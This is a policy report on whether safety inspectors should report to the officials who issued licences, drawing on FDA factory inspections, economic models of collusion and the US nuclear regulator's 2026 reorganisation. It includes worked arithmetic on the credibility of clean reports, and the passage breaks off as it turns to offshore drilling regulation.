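# Separating safety inspectors from licensing officials: reporting lines, credibility and the evaluation of AI systems

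## How a reporting line can change what an inspector's finding is worth

Governments require companies to have a licence to run nuclear plants, drug factories, airlines and oil rigs. A licensing official grants, renews or amends the licence and answers for that decision afterwards. An inspector checks whether the licensed plant, product or operator is safe and follows the rules, then records a conclusion, called a finding, which includes a grade of seriousness. An inspector's reporting line is the chain of people who assign, appraise, pay or overrule the inspector and who receive the findings. In some regulators, that chain includes the officials who granted the licence. Where it should run is still disputed, and the US regulators of nuclear power and offshore drilling both changed theirs in 2026. AI developers now let outside organisations test their models, and readers of the results face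 a similar difficulty.

Hardly anyone who relies on an inspector's finding can repeat the inspection. A patient cannot inspect the factory that made her pills, so she has to judge whether the inspector was competent and whether anyone changed the finding before it reached her. In this report, a finding's credibility is how far a reader in her position is justified in believing it.

### Why a serious finding embarrasses the licensing official

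An official who grants a licence is in effect publicly predicting that the holder will operate safely. If an inspector later records a serious defect, either the plant has deteriorated since the decision or the official misjudged it. The second explanation reflects badly on the official and casts doubt on their decisions about other plants, which probably relied on the same methods.

*Reputational contagion and optimal regulatory forbearance* (Morrison and White, 2013) models this spread in banking. One bank's failure can undermine confidence in the regulator's competence, and depositors then withdraw money from unconnected banks that the same regulator chartered. An earlier version, *Contagion and Forbearance* (2013), ties the danger to regulators who start with a poor reputation. The regulator's best response can be to go easy on the failing bank in private, which gives even a conscientious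 official a reason to keep a bad finding quiet.

Past licences can also make a finding harder to act on. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) both approves medicines and inspects the factories that make them. According to the news organisation ProPublica, the FDA has granted the Indian drugmaker Sun Pharma more than 250 approvals for generic drugs since the late 2000s, while its inspectors kept raising concerns about the company's factories. Peter Baker, a former FDA inspector, said of such companies, "They grew to be monsters and now we can't go back." Janet Woodcock, who led the FDA's drug-approval centre for more than two decades, said the agency knew which factories performed poorly but feared lawsuits from companies it turned away because of their past behaviour.

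### The path of one finding

For most of the period described here, the FDA's inspectors of foreign factories belonged to the agency's Office of Regulatory Affairs, while the Center for Drug Evaluation and Research approved drugs. The inspectors therefore did not work for the people who had approved the drugs, but the Center could still decide what to do about their findings.

Inspectors can only find problems at the sites they are sent to. The GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, reported in 2008 that the FDA generally inspected a foreign plant only if an application for a new drug named it, and that it reached fewer than 11 percent of foreign plants in a year. Where inspectors went therefore depended largely on which drugs were up for approval, and a factory making only drugs approved long before could wait a long time. Long waits continued after that report. ProPublica found that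 the FDA had not sent inspectors to a Glenmark Pharmaceuticals factory in Madhya Pradesh since before the COVID-19 pandemic, although the plant accounted for an outsized share of recalls for pills that did not dissolve properly. When inspectors did go, they found problems. This is weak evidence that anyone was protecting a licence, because a 2022 GAO report described postponed inspections and persistent vacancies among the FDA's foreign inspectors, which would explain the delay just as well.

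When inspectors then write up their findings, a manager can ask for softer wording or an inspector can leave something out, and either can happen without leaving a trace. The inspectors who spent two weeks at a Sun Pharma factory in western India in 2022 do not seem to have held back. They reported finding what looked like metal shavings on equipment, as well as records of "blackish" contaminated vials that had gone to the United States.

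The FDA then gives the inspection one of three grades: no action indicated, voluntary action indicated, or official action indicated, the last of which can lead to a warning letter. *A bum rap from FDA's FACTS database*, an article in the drug manufacturing trade publication The Gold Sheet, explains that the inspectors' office enters only a recommended grade in the agency's database. Drawing on the GAO, the article complains that the FDA's information systems made some foreign plants look worse than they deserved. The GAO said in 2008 that inconsistent databases made it hard to tell how the agency had classified a given inspection. In 2022 it reported that the FDA had reclassified some inspections and had taken steps to make grading more consistent. Some regrading is necessary because two inspectors may grade the same fault differently. But if the reasons for a more lenient grade aren't on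 record, a company that sees a correction and a sceptical patient who sees a favour have no way to prove each other wrong.

Even when a finding survives all of this, the agency can waive its consequences. The FDA banned the Sun Pharma factory from exporting to the United States, then exempted more than a dozen of its drugs from the ban. ProPublica counted similar exemptions for more than 20 other factories over a dozen years, covering at least 150 drugs or ingredients. Woodcock approved such exemptions as head of the approval centre until 2020, and her successor continued them. The agency had a serious reason, its fear of shortages, and it required extra quality checks, some of them done by independent laboratories or verified by outside consultants. Inspectors replied that these safeguards relied on companies that the agency had banned partly for giving it unreliable test results. Whoever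 was right, the people who decided on the exemptions also ran the office that had let the drugs onto the market.

The last stage is publication. ProPublica found in a separate investigation that for decades the FDA blacked out the names of generic drugs when it released reports on foreign factories. A reader could learn that pigeons had infested a storeroom but not which medicine the factory made. The FDA said that federal law on confidential commercial information required this, and former officials traced the practice to lawyers who feared suits from drugmakers. Woodcock favoured releasing the names. The redactions shielded licensing decisions, because a finding without a drug's name cannot easily count against that drug's approval, though nothing suggests that anyone designed them for this purpose.

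### Three different complaints, and some arithmetic

Critics of shared reporting lines tend to conflate three claims: that managers alter findings, that inspectors expect this and write less in the first place, and that outsiders come to disbelieve even honest findings because they can't tell them from altered ones. These claims need different evidence. An auditor can check for alteration by comparing drafts with final reports, but this won't reveal self-censorship, because what an inspector held back was never in a draft. Outsiders can also disbelieve findings when nobody has altered them.

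*Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) makes a related distinction between a supervisor who misreports what he saw and one who agrees in advance not to look. Drafts would not expose the second kind either.

Suppose that one plant in ten has a serious defect, and that inspectors detect 80% of the defects and never raise a false alarm. Of 1,000 plants, 100 have a serious defect, and inspectors catch 80 of them. The 20 they miss receive clean reports, as do the 900 sound plants, so about 2.2% of the 920 plants with clean reports have a serious defect. If managers suppress half of the detections, another 40 defective plants receive clean reports, and the share rises to 60 of 960, or about 6.3%.

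| Share of detections suppressed | Plants reported as defective | Plants with a clean report | Defective plants among the clean reports | Chance of a defect after a clean report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 920 | 20 | 2.2% |
| Half | 40 | 960 | 60 | 6.3% |
| All | 0 | 1,000 | 100 | 10% |

If a share p of plants is defective, inspectors detect a share d of the defects, and managers suppress a share s of the detections, then the chance of a defect after a clean report is p(1 − d(1 − s)) / (1 − pd(1 − s)). A reader may know p and d fairly well from past experience, but the agency has less reason to publish s than either of them.

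The same table covers self-censorship. If no manager overrules anyone, but inspectors leave out half of the serious defects they find because they expect to lose the argument, the risk behind a clean report is again 6.3%, and the paperwork shows no sign of a problem. Disbelief matters even when an agency suppresses nothing. A reader who thinks it equally likely that the agency suppresses none or half of these findings should put the chance of a defect after a clean report at about 4.3%, almost twice the true figure. This also harms the 900 sound plants, whose clean reports now reassure people less than they should. Adverse findings keep their full value in the example, since inspectors raise no false alarms.

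Real inspectors do raise false alarms. If they wrongly flagged one sound plant in ten, they would report 90 sound plants alongside the 80 defective ones, and more than half of the adverse findings would be mistaken. A manager who struck out only the mistaken findings would make the remaining ones more reliable. So a count of overruled findings cannot by itself show how much suppression there is.

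The assumed defect rate is close to the rate in one set of real inspection grades. DCAT Value Chain Insights' *Evaluating FDA's Foreign Mfg Inspections*, which summarises GAO figures for the fiscal years 2018 to 2020, reports that 244 of 2,286 foreign inspections, a little under 11%, received the most serious grade. The true rate of serious defects could be higher or lower, because the recorded grades may reflect missed defects or regrading.

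### The range of designs

In the simplest arrangement, one manager oversees both licensing and inspection. As part of the ordinary job, that manager can reassign inspectors, ask them to rewrite findings, lower a finding's grade and write the inspectors' appraisals.

Internal separation puts inspectors and licensing officials in different offices whose reporting lines meet only at the head of the agency. This protects the writing of findings fairly well, but it protects enforcement and publication less, because the head who settles disputes between the offices is also responsible for the licences. The FDA's exemptions show a further weakness, since a finding may still go to the licensing side for a decision even when the inspector has a separate boss.

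With a separate agency, inspectors and licensing officials have different heads and usually different budgets. Canada moved towards this arrangement in aviation. Hiriart, Martimort and Pouyet (2010), in *The Public Management of Risk*, recount that its Department of Transport once set the safety standards, ran airports and air traffic control, licensed carriers and crews, enforced its own rules and investigated crashes. Concern about the department's independence grew until the government created a Canadian Aviation Safety Board to investigate crashes. Even a separate inspectorate may depend on the licensing agency to act on its findings, if only that agency can suspend a licence.

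Inspectors can also report directly to a board, a legislature or the public. This can be combined with any of the other three arrangements, since an inspector in a shared office could have a right to publish and one in a separate agency might not. Direct reporting keeps anyone from suppressing a finding after the inspector has written it, but it doesn't reveal problems at a plant that nobody chose to inspect.

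Reformers often use "independence" to mean separating the whole regulator from the ministry or agency that promotes the industry. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses it this way in its 2018 guide to organising a nuclear regulator, where independence "concerns the separation of the regulatory body from the promoters of nuclear technology". The guide says that a regulator's credibility with the public depends on whether people regard it as independent of the companies it regulates and of government bodies that promote the technology. It suggests a direct reporting line to the highest levels of government as one way of holding a regulator to account. But it lists both licensing and inspection among the regulator's core functions, and it lets each country organise the regulator internally by function, technical field or type of facility.

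A regulator can therefore satisfy the IAEA's test of independence while its inspectors work for the people who issued the licences. Conversely, a ministry that promotes an industry could house an inspectorate with its own chief and its own right to publish. The two separations deal with different pressures. A promotional ministry wants the industry to grow, whereas a licensing official wants a past decision to look sound, even if the government has no interest in growth. The IAEA guide does apply the principle against self-review to audits of the regulator's own management system, where auditors "should not assess their own work".

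### What economists say about collusion

The standard economic model has three parties. In Tirole's (1985) version, set out in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, the working paper that preceded his 1986 article, a principal hires an agent to do some work and a supervisor to watch the agent. In one of his examples, the agent is a worker who makes parts and the supervisor is a production engineer who samples them for faults. If the principal can see every payment, she can get honest reports cheaply by paying the engineer a fixed wage, since the engineer then gains nothing from lying. She can then reward the worker according to the engineer's report.

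Once the engineer and the worker can make transfers that the principal cannot see, the engineer reports fewer faults than he found, the worker collects a larger reward, and they share the gain. In Tirole's extreme case, where the principal observes only delivery, the report is worthless and she would do better not to hire an engineer. If she can later observe some outcome related to quality, she can tie the engineer's pay to it and recover part of the information. Tirole expects most hidden transfers in practice to take forms other than money. He also argues that long relationships help to enforce such deals, which he thinks explains why some governments keep independent and mobile corps of civil servants.

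Tirole does not apply this to licensing officials himself, but it can be extended to them by treating the public as the principal, the inspector as the supervisor, and the official whose past decision is under test as the agent. When the official also manages the inspector, hidden transfers are easy to arrange, because a manager already hands out good appraisals and pleasant assignments, and no one has to propose a deal.

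*Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior* (Laffont and Martimort, 1999) shows that splitting regulatory tasks and monitoring among several self-interested regulators can reduce their room for wasteful deals. Hiriart and colleagues explain that "Chinese walls" keep each regulator from knowing what the other knows, which makes any side deal with the company less efficient. Their own model separates the monitor who inspects before an accident from the one who investigates afterwards. A single monitor could spread bribes over both occasions, making them easier to hide. With two monitors, the first risks the second discovering both the company's carelessness and the deal that covered it up. Hiriart and colleagues therefore questioned a decision by the US Department of Energy to merge enforcement work from two of its safety offices into one.

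These results give only limited support for separation. They concern companies that buy off monitors, and have little bearing on an official who simply dislikes being proved wrong. Hiriart and colleagues also cite contrary work by Shleifer and Vishny, in which several officials, each demanding a bribe from the same company, together extract more than a single official would.

### What separation costs

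The most obvious drawback of separation is lost information. The licensing official knows why the agency accepted a particular valve or test, the inspector knows how the plant really runs, and each does a worse job without the other. Martimort (1999), in *Renegotiation design with multiple regulators*, finds another drawback in theory. With two regulators instead of one, the company keeps less of the profit it gets from its private information, but resources are also allocated less efficiently. According to the IAEA guide, a single body makes for clear responsibilities and a consistent approach, and a country with several bodies should have formal liaison between them to prevent gaps and overlaps.

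A committee set up by the US Attorney General split over this trade-off when it proposed reforms to federal agencies in 1941, as Shulman (1981) describes in *Separation of Functions in Formal Licensing Adjudications*. A minority wanted one agency to make the rules and a different one to decide cases. The majority thought this would cost too much and duplicate work. It preferred to keep prosecutors and decision-makers in one agency but forbid them to consult privately about pending cases. Congress adopted the majority's approach in the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946.

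The rule is now section 554(d) of title 5 of the U.S. Code. An employee who presides over a formal hearing may not be "subject to the supervision or direction" of anyone who investigates or prosecutes for the agency. Investigators and prosecutors may not help decide their own case or a factually related one, or advise on the decision, except as witnesses or counsel in public proceedings. The Energy Department's similar rule for nuclear safety penalties, *Separation of functions* in the eCFR, can disqualify a person from the decision because of his reporting line.

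Section 554(d) protects an accused company from a judge who takes orders from the investigator, but it does not stop a licensing official from assigning, appraising or promoting an inspector. It applies only where a statute requires a decision on the record after a hearing, and section 554(a) excludes proceedings in which the decision rests solely on inspections, tests or elections. The heads of the agency and applications for initial licences are also exempt. Congress thought that a first licence resembled rule-making because it looked to the future, depended mostly on policy and involved no accusation, so officials could safely consult the staff who knew the subject. The exemption did not cover renewals because they often involve a review of the holder's past conduct. Shulman argues that the line is less clear than this, and points to a Senate committee's statement that agencies should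 not use the exemption in accusatory cases with sharply disputed facts.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects US reactors, went further than the Act required and kept its commissioners apart from staff even in initial licensing cases. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island reactor, the presidential commission of inquiry called those rules "unnecessarily stringent", and its chief counsel blamed them in part for strained communication within the agency. A second inquiry found that the rules had cut the commissioners off from the employees who knew most about the safety questions before them. Shulman, who reports these criticisms, wrote his article while on leave from his university to work for the NRC's general counsel, so he was close to the agency he described. The rules separated staff from the commissioners who judged cases, and separating inspectors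 from licensing staff might do more or less harm.

The Environmental Protection Agency tried to avoid the problem by keeping its staff neutral. At a hearing on a water permit for the Seabrook nuclear plant, it told staff not to argue for any result, so that they could properly advise the agency's head afterwards. An environmental group sued unsuccessfully, arguing that employees with a duty to protect the environment had given up their role as its advocates.

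## The US nuclear regulator, from the 1974 split to the 2026 reorganization

Until 1974 one US agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, both promoted nuclear power and regulated it. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 required it to continue the weapons programme, promote private use of atomic energy and protect the public from radiation, according to an early edition of a short history by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Its regulators therefore had to keep people safe without regulating so heavily that the industry stopped growing. The NRC acknowledges in its *History* that this was difficult, especially in a new industry.

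### What Congress separated in 1974

Congress abolished the commission in the *Energy Reorganization Act of 1974*. It moved research and development to a new Energy Research and Development Administration, and regulation to the NRC. The Senate Committee on Government Operations recommended the bill because the government's energy research was "fragmented and uncoordinated" and the regulation of nuclear power needed upgrading. The committee listed research first, so the split was probably motivated partly by a wish to tidy up energy policy, as well as by worries about safety.

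After the split, reactor regulators no longer worked for an agency with a duty to promote reactors, which is what the IAEA means by independence. Congress specified much less about reporting lines inside the new agency. It created three named offices, for reactor regulation, nuclear materials safety and research, but none for inspection. The law firm Morgan Lewis explains in *NRC Reorganization Aligns Staff to Changes in Commission's Strategic Direction* that the NRC cannot abolish the named offices without a new law, and that the commissioners who head the agency appoint their directors. Inspection is also a statutory duty, but the regional offices that do most of it have no such protection. The NRC can therefore change whom inspectors report to with its commissioners' approval, without a vote in Congress.

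The Act includes one duty on companies that helps inspectors. Section 206, reprinted in Virginia Tech's *Noncompliance*, requires directors and responsible officers of firms that build, own, operate or supply a licensed plant to report any defect that could create a substantial safety hazard. These reports reach the NRC without passing through an inspector's manager, though companies have their own reasons not to report defects.

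### An inspection office that came and went

The NRC once had a separate Office of Inspection and Enforcement. Its director was among the agency's most senior staff, and under a 1980 reorganisation plan the post was one of a few that the chairman could fill only with the other commissioners' consent. Morgan Lewis names two successors to the office, an Office of Investigations, which dates from 1982, and an Office of Enforcement. CNN's Nilsen (2026), in *Trump has undermined the agency tasked with making sure America never has*, counts the separate enforcement office among the reforms that followed the Three Mile Island accident.

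One successor's investigators looked into alleged wrongdoing by companies, and the other's enforcement staff dealt with violations after someone had found them. Neither office carried out routine inspections. Inspectors worked for four regional offices, and most plants also had two resident inspectors, who worked at the site and saw the plant on ordinary days.

At headquarters, the Office of Nuclear Reactor Regulation handled both licensing and oversight. Before 2026 its duties also included siting, rulemaking and incident response, according to an older version of the NRC's *Office of Nuclear Reactor Regulation*. The regional administrators reported to a deputy executive director rather than to that office, so the officials who licensed a plant did not manage the inspectors who visited it. But the office was also involved in the oversight programme that those inspectors carried out. In the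 terms used earlier, the NRC had internal separation for its field inspectors, while some of the headquarters staff who supported them belonged to the same office as the licensing officials.

Before the 2026 arrangement for advanced reactors, the NRC had already tried combining licensing and inspection more closely for new reactors. It set up an Office of New Reactors in 2006, when it expected a wave of applications, and later merged it back into the main reactor office. The NRC's *Office of New Reactors* shows a division for licensing and another for construction inspection, both under one director.

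### Executive Order 14300

President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, on reforming the NRC, in May 2025. In section 4 he told the agency to reorganise so as to "promote the expeditious processing of license applications and the adoption of innovative technology". The order also gives the NRC 18 months to decide on a licence for a new reactor and 12 months for a renewal, and limits the fees it can recover if it runs late (*NRC Launches Major Reorganization as Licensing Deadlines and Reform Workload Intensify*, in the trade magazine POWER, 2026).

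On 4 February 2026 the NRC (2026) announced that it would reorganise around three "business lines": new reactors, operating reactors, and nuclear materials and waste. It promised to integrate licensing and inspection within each line, creating "a single point of accountability" and bringing the two teams together from the start of a project. The chairman, Ho Nieh, said the reorganisation was also meant to make the regional offices carry out safety programmes more consistently. The agency also cited the ADVANCE Act, a 2024 law meant to speed nuclear deployment, and an executive order on cutting the federal workforce.

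Reactor developers and their advocates had long argued for something similar. According to POWER, they complained that separating licensing, inspection and oversight made it harder to engage with the agency early and keep to a schedule. The complaint is reasonable. If a reviewer accepts one way of meeting a requirement and an inspector later expects another, the builder may have to redo finished work, and neither office is accountable for the delay.

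Making one manager accountable would remove that excuse, but that manager would also have the motive described earlier for playing down a serious finding at a plant their own staff had licensed. The deadlines make this worse, because they measure how fast the agency decides on a licence while the order sets no comparable measure for how many defects its inspectors catch.

Outsiders saw much the same purpose in the change. Morgan Lewis, which advises nuclear companies, concluded that it "solidifies the agency's focus on licensing activities". Staff were less sure that it would change much. Three people at the agency told E&E News that leaders were calling it a "flattening". Camacho (2026), in *NRC weighs slashing inspections as part of a wider agency shake-up*, reports that employees saw the reorganisation more as a bureaucratic and political move than as a change to their daily work.

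### Operating reactors: inspectors move further from licensing

The NRC put licensing and inspection of operating power reactors in different offices, despite the promise to integrate the two functions within each business line. It combined them nearly everywhere else.

| What the NRC regulates | Who licenses it | Who inspects or oversees it |
|---|---|---|
| Operating power reactors | Office of Nuclear Reactor Regulation | Office of the Chief Nuclear Reactor Inspector |
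| Advanced reactors before commercial operation | Office of Advanced Reactors | Office of Advanced Reactors, drawing on the Chief Inspector's staff |
| Reactors that do not generate power | Office of Nuclear Reactor Regulation | Office of Nuclear Reactor Regulation |
| Nuclear materials, fuel facilities and waste | Office of Nuclear Material Safety and Safeguards | Office of Nuclear Material Safety and Safeguards |
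| Control-room operators at commercial power reactors | Office of the Chief Nuclear Reactor Inspector | Office of the Chief Nuclear Reactor Inspector |

In its April 2026 plan, *Office of the Chief Nuclear Reactor Inspector*, the NRC placed the four regional administrators under the director of this new office and limited their responsibilities to reactors. Regional staff still make routine decisions, but higher-level ones go to the director, who is supposed to keep them consistent across the country.

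The office handles most of the steps in producing and grading a finding. According to the NRC's fuller description, published after it set up the office and also titled *Office of the Chief Nuclear Reactor Inspector*, a national team schedules all routine inspections of operating reactors. Regional divisions carry them out and supervise the resident inspectors. A branch at headquarters runs the process for grading the seriousness of each finding, and another branch does the risk calculations behind the grades. Licensing officials can still dispute a grade, but they do not manage the people who assign it.

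Field inspectors already had separate managers, so the larger change is at headquarters. The NRC's current *Office of Nuclear Reactor Regulation* lists the office's work on operating power plants as licensing, security and incident response, and no longer mentions oversight. Of the changes made in 2026, this one does the most to protect findings from the officials who issued the licences those findings might discredit.

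The separation is still internal. Both offices are under the Executive Director for Operations, who is also responsible for licensing, so a serious dispute between them would go to someone with an interest in both sides. The NRC expects the two directors to coordinate closely and form an "effective partnership". That could mean sharing what each office knows about a valve or a test, which would reduce the information lost through separation, or it could mean settling disagreements before anyone writes them down. An outsider would have trouble telling which had happened.

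A single director over all four regions can correct any differences in how they grade the same fault. But a director who is too lenient affects every operating plant in the country, whereas a lenient regional administrator affected only about a quarter of them. The NRC first filled the post with an acting director, Jeremy Groom, and also had acting heads in the southern region and in the division that supports inspections. People in temporary posts may find it harder to stand up to a senior colleague, though nothing on record suggests that any of these officials gave way.

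The new office also does some licensing. Its regional divisions examine and license reactor control-room operators, and they also inspect the plants where those operators work. An inspector who blamed an event on poor operator training might therefore embarrass colleagues in the same division. The potential conflict is smaller than it would be if the office licensed plants, because one operator's licence matters much less than permission to run a reactor.

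### Advanced reactors and materials: one office for both

For advanced reactors, new designs that mostly have yet to operate commercially, however, the NRC combined licensing and construction inspection in one office. It created the Office of Advanced Reactors to "promote the expeditious review" of applications, as it wrote in *Office of Advanced Reactors*, and made the same office responsible for the construction inspection programme. Responsibility for a reactor passes to the two separate offices for operating plants only when it begins commercial operation.

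The NRC chose Jeremy Bowen as the first director, and Nieh praised his record in leading the licensing of new and advanced reactors. Bowen leads the team that issues permits and is also the "programmatic lead" for construction inspection. He reports to a deputy executive director.

A later and more detailed document, *Office of Advanced Reactors*, shows how close licensing and inspection are. One division issues permits and licences. In another, an oversight branch plans inspections, develops new ways of overseeing advanced designs and tracks ITAAC ("inspections, tests, analyses, and acceptance criteria"), the checks that a builder must pass to show that the finished plant matches its licence. The NRC must find that the builder has met these criteria before the plant may operate. The office that approved the design therefore also tracks whether the completed plant meets them.

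A separate opinion would be most useful during construction, when much of the evidence about a design becomes available. No one yet has years of operating experience with the reactor, and a weld or a concrete wall is easier to inspect before it is covered. A serious finding at this stage is also awkward for a licensing official, because the licence is recent and the official cannot plausibly blame ageing equipment.

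The conflict is softer because the Office of Advanced Reactors draws its construction inspectors from the Chief Inspector's office, with help from the national scheduling team. If those inspectors keep their usual managers, Bowen's office decides what they inspect but does not write their appraisals. That would leave them freer to report an unwelcome finding than inspectors who worked for him permanently. It would not help with problems in parts of the plant that the programme never sent them to inspect.

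The reorganization gave inspectors of operating reactors their own chief, but the Office of Nuclear Material Safety and Safeguards has no such arrangement. The office covers users of nuclear materials, spent fuel storage and transport, fuel facilities, and the dismantling of old plants. Each of these programmes will "house their own inspection, licensing, and program functions", the agency wrote in *Office of Nuclear Material Safety and Safeguards*. The regional staff who do this work now report to the office, so materials inspectors no longer report to a regional administrator outside the licensing office.

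The main reactor office likewise continues to license and oversee reactors that do not generate power, and to license their operators, according to the April plan in *Office of Nuclear Reactor Regulation*. It also took over most of the Office of Nuclear Security and Incident Response, which the NRC created after the September 2001 attacks and has now dissolved. Security inspections at power plants went to the Chief Inspector.

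The NRC has not publicly explained why it separates inspection from licensing for operating reactors but combines them elsewhere. Materials programmes are smaller, so a second office for each might not justify its cost. For advanced reactors, the executive order's emphasis on speed is a more likely reason.

### Enforcement, investigations and dissent

The Office of Enforcement, which the NRC had kept separate from licensing and inspection, lost its independence within the agency. Its staff moved to the materials office and the Chief Inspector's office, and a branch under the Chief Inspector supervises the whole enforcement programme. In its April plan, the NRC accepted that it might lose some of the efficiency of a central office, but expected stronger collaboration between licensing, inspection and enforcement in return.

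Collaboration can help, but someone who had no part in the licence or the inspection can review a disputed finding without having to defend earlier work. In the materials office, one director is now responsible for the licensing official, the inspector and at least some of the enforcement staff. The Chief Inspector's branch may catch inconsistent treatment, but it is further removed from the case. Morgan Lewis found it unclear from the plan which offices would handle day-to-day enforcement. The later description includes enforcement and allegation work in the regions, the materials office and the main reactor office.

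The Office of Investigations became a division of the Chief Inspector's office. The NRC's reason is that reactors take up about 70 percent of its effort. The division still investigates wrongdoing by companies and their contractors, issues subpoenas and refers cases to the Department of Justice. But it now serves licensing offices from inside the inspection office, and one deputy director oversees both inspection and investigations. That could speed up a case in which an inspector suspects falsified records, but it is awkward if the investigators find that inspectors had overlooked those records for years.

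The programme for staff dissent also moved, from the Office of Enforcement to a branch under the Chief Inspector. It lets NRC employees decline to concur with a document through the Non-Concurrence Process, or submit a differing professional opinion against an agency position. The move may make little difference to employees in the licensing office. But an inspector who thinks the Chief Inspector's managers have graded a finding too leniently must now use a programme that those managers run. They do not necessarily decide each case, and the NRC could send such a dispute to someone outside the office. Unless it does, inspectors may not use the programme because they expect to lose.

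The dissent process was already a concern before the move. In June 2025, the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, a non-profit that promotes advanced reactors, brought together former commissioners, senior managers and staff to discuss the agency's internal culture. *Improving Nuclear Regulatory Commission Organizational Culture* (Lutz and Cole, 2025) followed with recommendations that covered formal dissent.

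### Fewer inspection hours and fewer recorded findings

While the NRC was moving its inspectors, it also decided to reduce their routine inspections. On 25 March 2026 the commissioners approved changes to the Reactor Oversight Process, the programme that has governed inspections of operating plants since 2000. The NRC (2026) estimated that routine ("baseline") inspection hours would fall by 38%. An internal document seen by CNN had put the cut at 40%. According to *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process*, the 38% includes savings the agency had already made in 2025 and others it had only proposed for security inspections.

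The NRC argued there that plants had become safer over 25 years and that several kinds of inspection took a lot of time and found very few problems. It would do some inspection work remotely, where documents and interviews were enough, and combine inspections in engineering, emergency preparedness and radiation protection. Each plant would keep at least two resident inspectors, who would take over some of the work of visiting regional teams.

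When an inspection finds little, that is a fair reason to cut it if the plants have few defects, but not if the inspectors missed them or if companies took care because they knew inspectors were coming. The NRC's long record of plant performance supports the first explanation but cannot rule out the others. One NRC staff member told Nilsen that inspectors had "found stuff the plants did not find", some of it with real safety significance.

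In the earlier example of 1,000 plants, 100 were defective, inspectors detected 80% of those, and about 2.2% of clean reports were wrong. If shorter inspections reduced detection to 60%, 40 defective plants would be among the 940 with clean reports, so about 4.3% of clean reports would be wrong. Managers who suppressed a quarter of the original detections would cause the same increase. Nobody has shown that a 38% cut in hours would lower detection this far, and well-chosen cuts might hardly lower it at all. But an agency can give its inspectors a better reporting line and still end up with less credible clean reports if they have too little time to inspect.

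Experience matters too, and the NRC has been losing it. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told a Senate hearing in May 2026 that the agency had lost 510 employees in 16 months and hired 59, as Bloomberg Government reported in *US Nuclear Regulators Show Concern Over Staffing Impacts on Work* (2026). He said the people who left were the most senior and that interns and fellows would replace them, according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*. The GAO's *Nuclear Power*, published in September, reported a similar net loss of about 500 people between July 2024 and June 2026, mostly through voluntary retirement. These figures cover the whole agency and don't include a separate count of experienced inspectors.

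The revised process also changes how the NRC decides whether a problem is "more than minor", and the agency expects its inspectors to record fewer findings of "very low safety significance". Companies must still correct the faults. A shorter list may help readers notice the serious items, but small faults sometimes form a pattern, which outsiders cannot see if the faults are not recorded.

### Less outside review of licensing decisions

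Executive Order 14300 also affects the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, which belongs to neither reporting line. The committee, a panel of experts that Congress established in 1957, reviews reactor safety and advises the commissioners. In section 4(b), Trump told the NRC to cut the committee's staff and functions to the legal minimum.

The agency published a rule to do so on 17 November 2026, as The Vanguard USA reported in *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026). The committee will concentrate on safety issues that are "novel or noteworthy". The NRC will no longer have to send it licence renewal applications, although the commissioners can still request a particular review. The committee also loses its power to recommend a new rule and receive an answer within 90 days. The changes take effect on 1 February 2027 unless the NRC receives significant objections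 by 17 December. Nieh said the committee's expertise would go where it mattered most, and its chairman, Greg Halnon, said the rule reflected its mission.

Saving effort on renewals is odd if the aim is to check licensing officials' judgement, because a renewal is when years of inspection findings should count for or against the company.

Another 2026 rule affects the separation that Congress made in 1974. Companies applying for a commercial licence may now reuse analysis and test data from demonstration reactors run with the Department of Energy, which inherited the old commission's energy research, or with the Department of Defense. FedScoop reports that critics, including the Union of Concerned Scientists, feared this would bypass independent civilian oversight. The NRC replied that it would still evaluate and decide each application itself. Reusing good data avoids needlessly repeating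 work, provided that the NRC's reviewers have the time and access to question how the promoters ran their tests.

### Questions from Congress, and the first findings since

Nieh defended the agency's independence at a conference in June 2026. Acharya reports in *'Independence does not mean isolation'* (2026) that Nieh argued regulators must act more quickly because demand for power is growing rapidly. Allison Macfarlane, a former NRC chair, had warned CNN in March about political influence on the regulator, citing collusion between the Japanese government and the operator of the Fukushima plant before its meltdown.

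On 18 September two senior Democrats on the committees that fund the agency, Senator Patty Murray and Representative Marcy Kaptur, sent Nieh 17 requests for information. Their letter, released by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026), gives the most space to a proposal to loosen radiation limits, but several requests bear on inspection. They asked for every non-concurrence and differing professional opinion about the reorganisation and the other reforms, with management's response to each. They asked which inspections the NRC had postponed or narrowed to make time for the reforms. They also asked what measures it would use to judge the reforms' results, including baseline figures for inspection findings and enforcement actions, and what would lead it to restore a requirement it had removed.

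The dissents would be especially informative because they would show what the agency's own staff thought before the public had any results to judge by. Murray and Kaptur gave the NRC 15 days to respond, but it does not appear to have published a reply.

Inspectors have continued to publish findings against companies. In September they reported two violations at Palisades, a Michigan plant that shut in 2022 and that its owner, Holtec, is trying to restart. Sensors detected raised levels of airborne radiation on two days in February, but staff did not take every required precaution and did not tell the radiation protection manager, according to Michigan Public's *Federal inspectors say Palisades failed to follow regulations on radiation exposure* (2026). Monitors on workers' lapels also showed elevated levels. Plant staff attributed these to cross-contamination, but the inspectors found that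 they had not evaluated the data behind that conclusion. Holtec said that it had corrected both problems and that no worker had come near the federal dose limit.

The NRC graded both violations as having very low safety significance and imposed no penalty. Such findings do little to embarrass the officials handling the restart, so they are a weak test of whether an inspector could record something worse. In a separate case in 2026, the NRC (2026) sent Holtec a formal letter after inspectors found a "chilled work environment", the agency's term for a workplace where employees hesitate to raise safety concerns.

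If inspectors record fewer findings in 2027 than in 2025, the count alone will not be enough to explain the drop. The plants may have improved, the inspectors may have had less time, managers may have become more lenient, or the new threshold may have excluded small faults. To separate these explanations, the NRC could inspect a sample of plants for the old number of hours and grade the results by both the old and the new rules.

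## US offshore drilling: one agency split in 2011 and merged again in 2026

In July 2026, five months after the NRC announced its reorganisation, the US Interior Department merged the agency that inspects offshore oil rigs with the agency that leases the seabed to oil companies. It had separated the two after an explosion and fire destroyed the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico on 20 April 2010, as the crew was finishing BP's Macondo exploratory well. Eleven workers died, and more than four million barrels of oil escaped into the Gulf.

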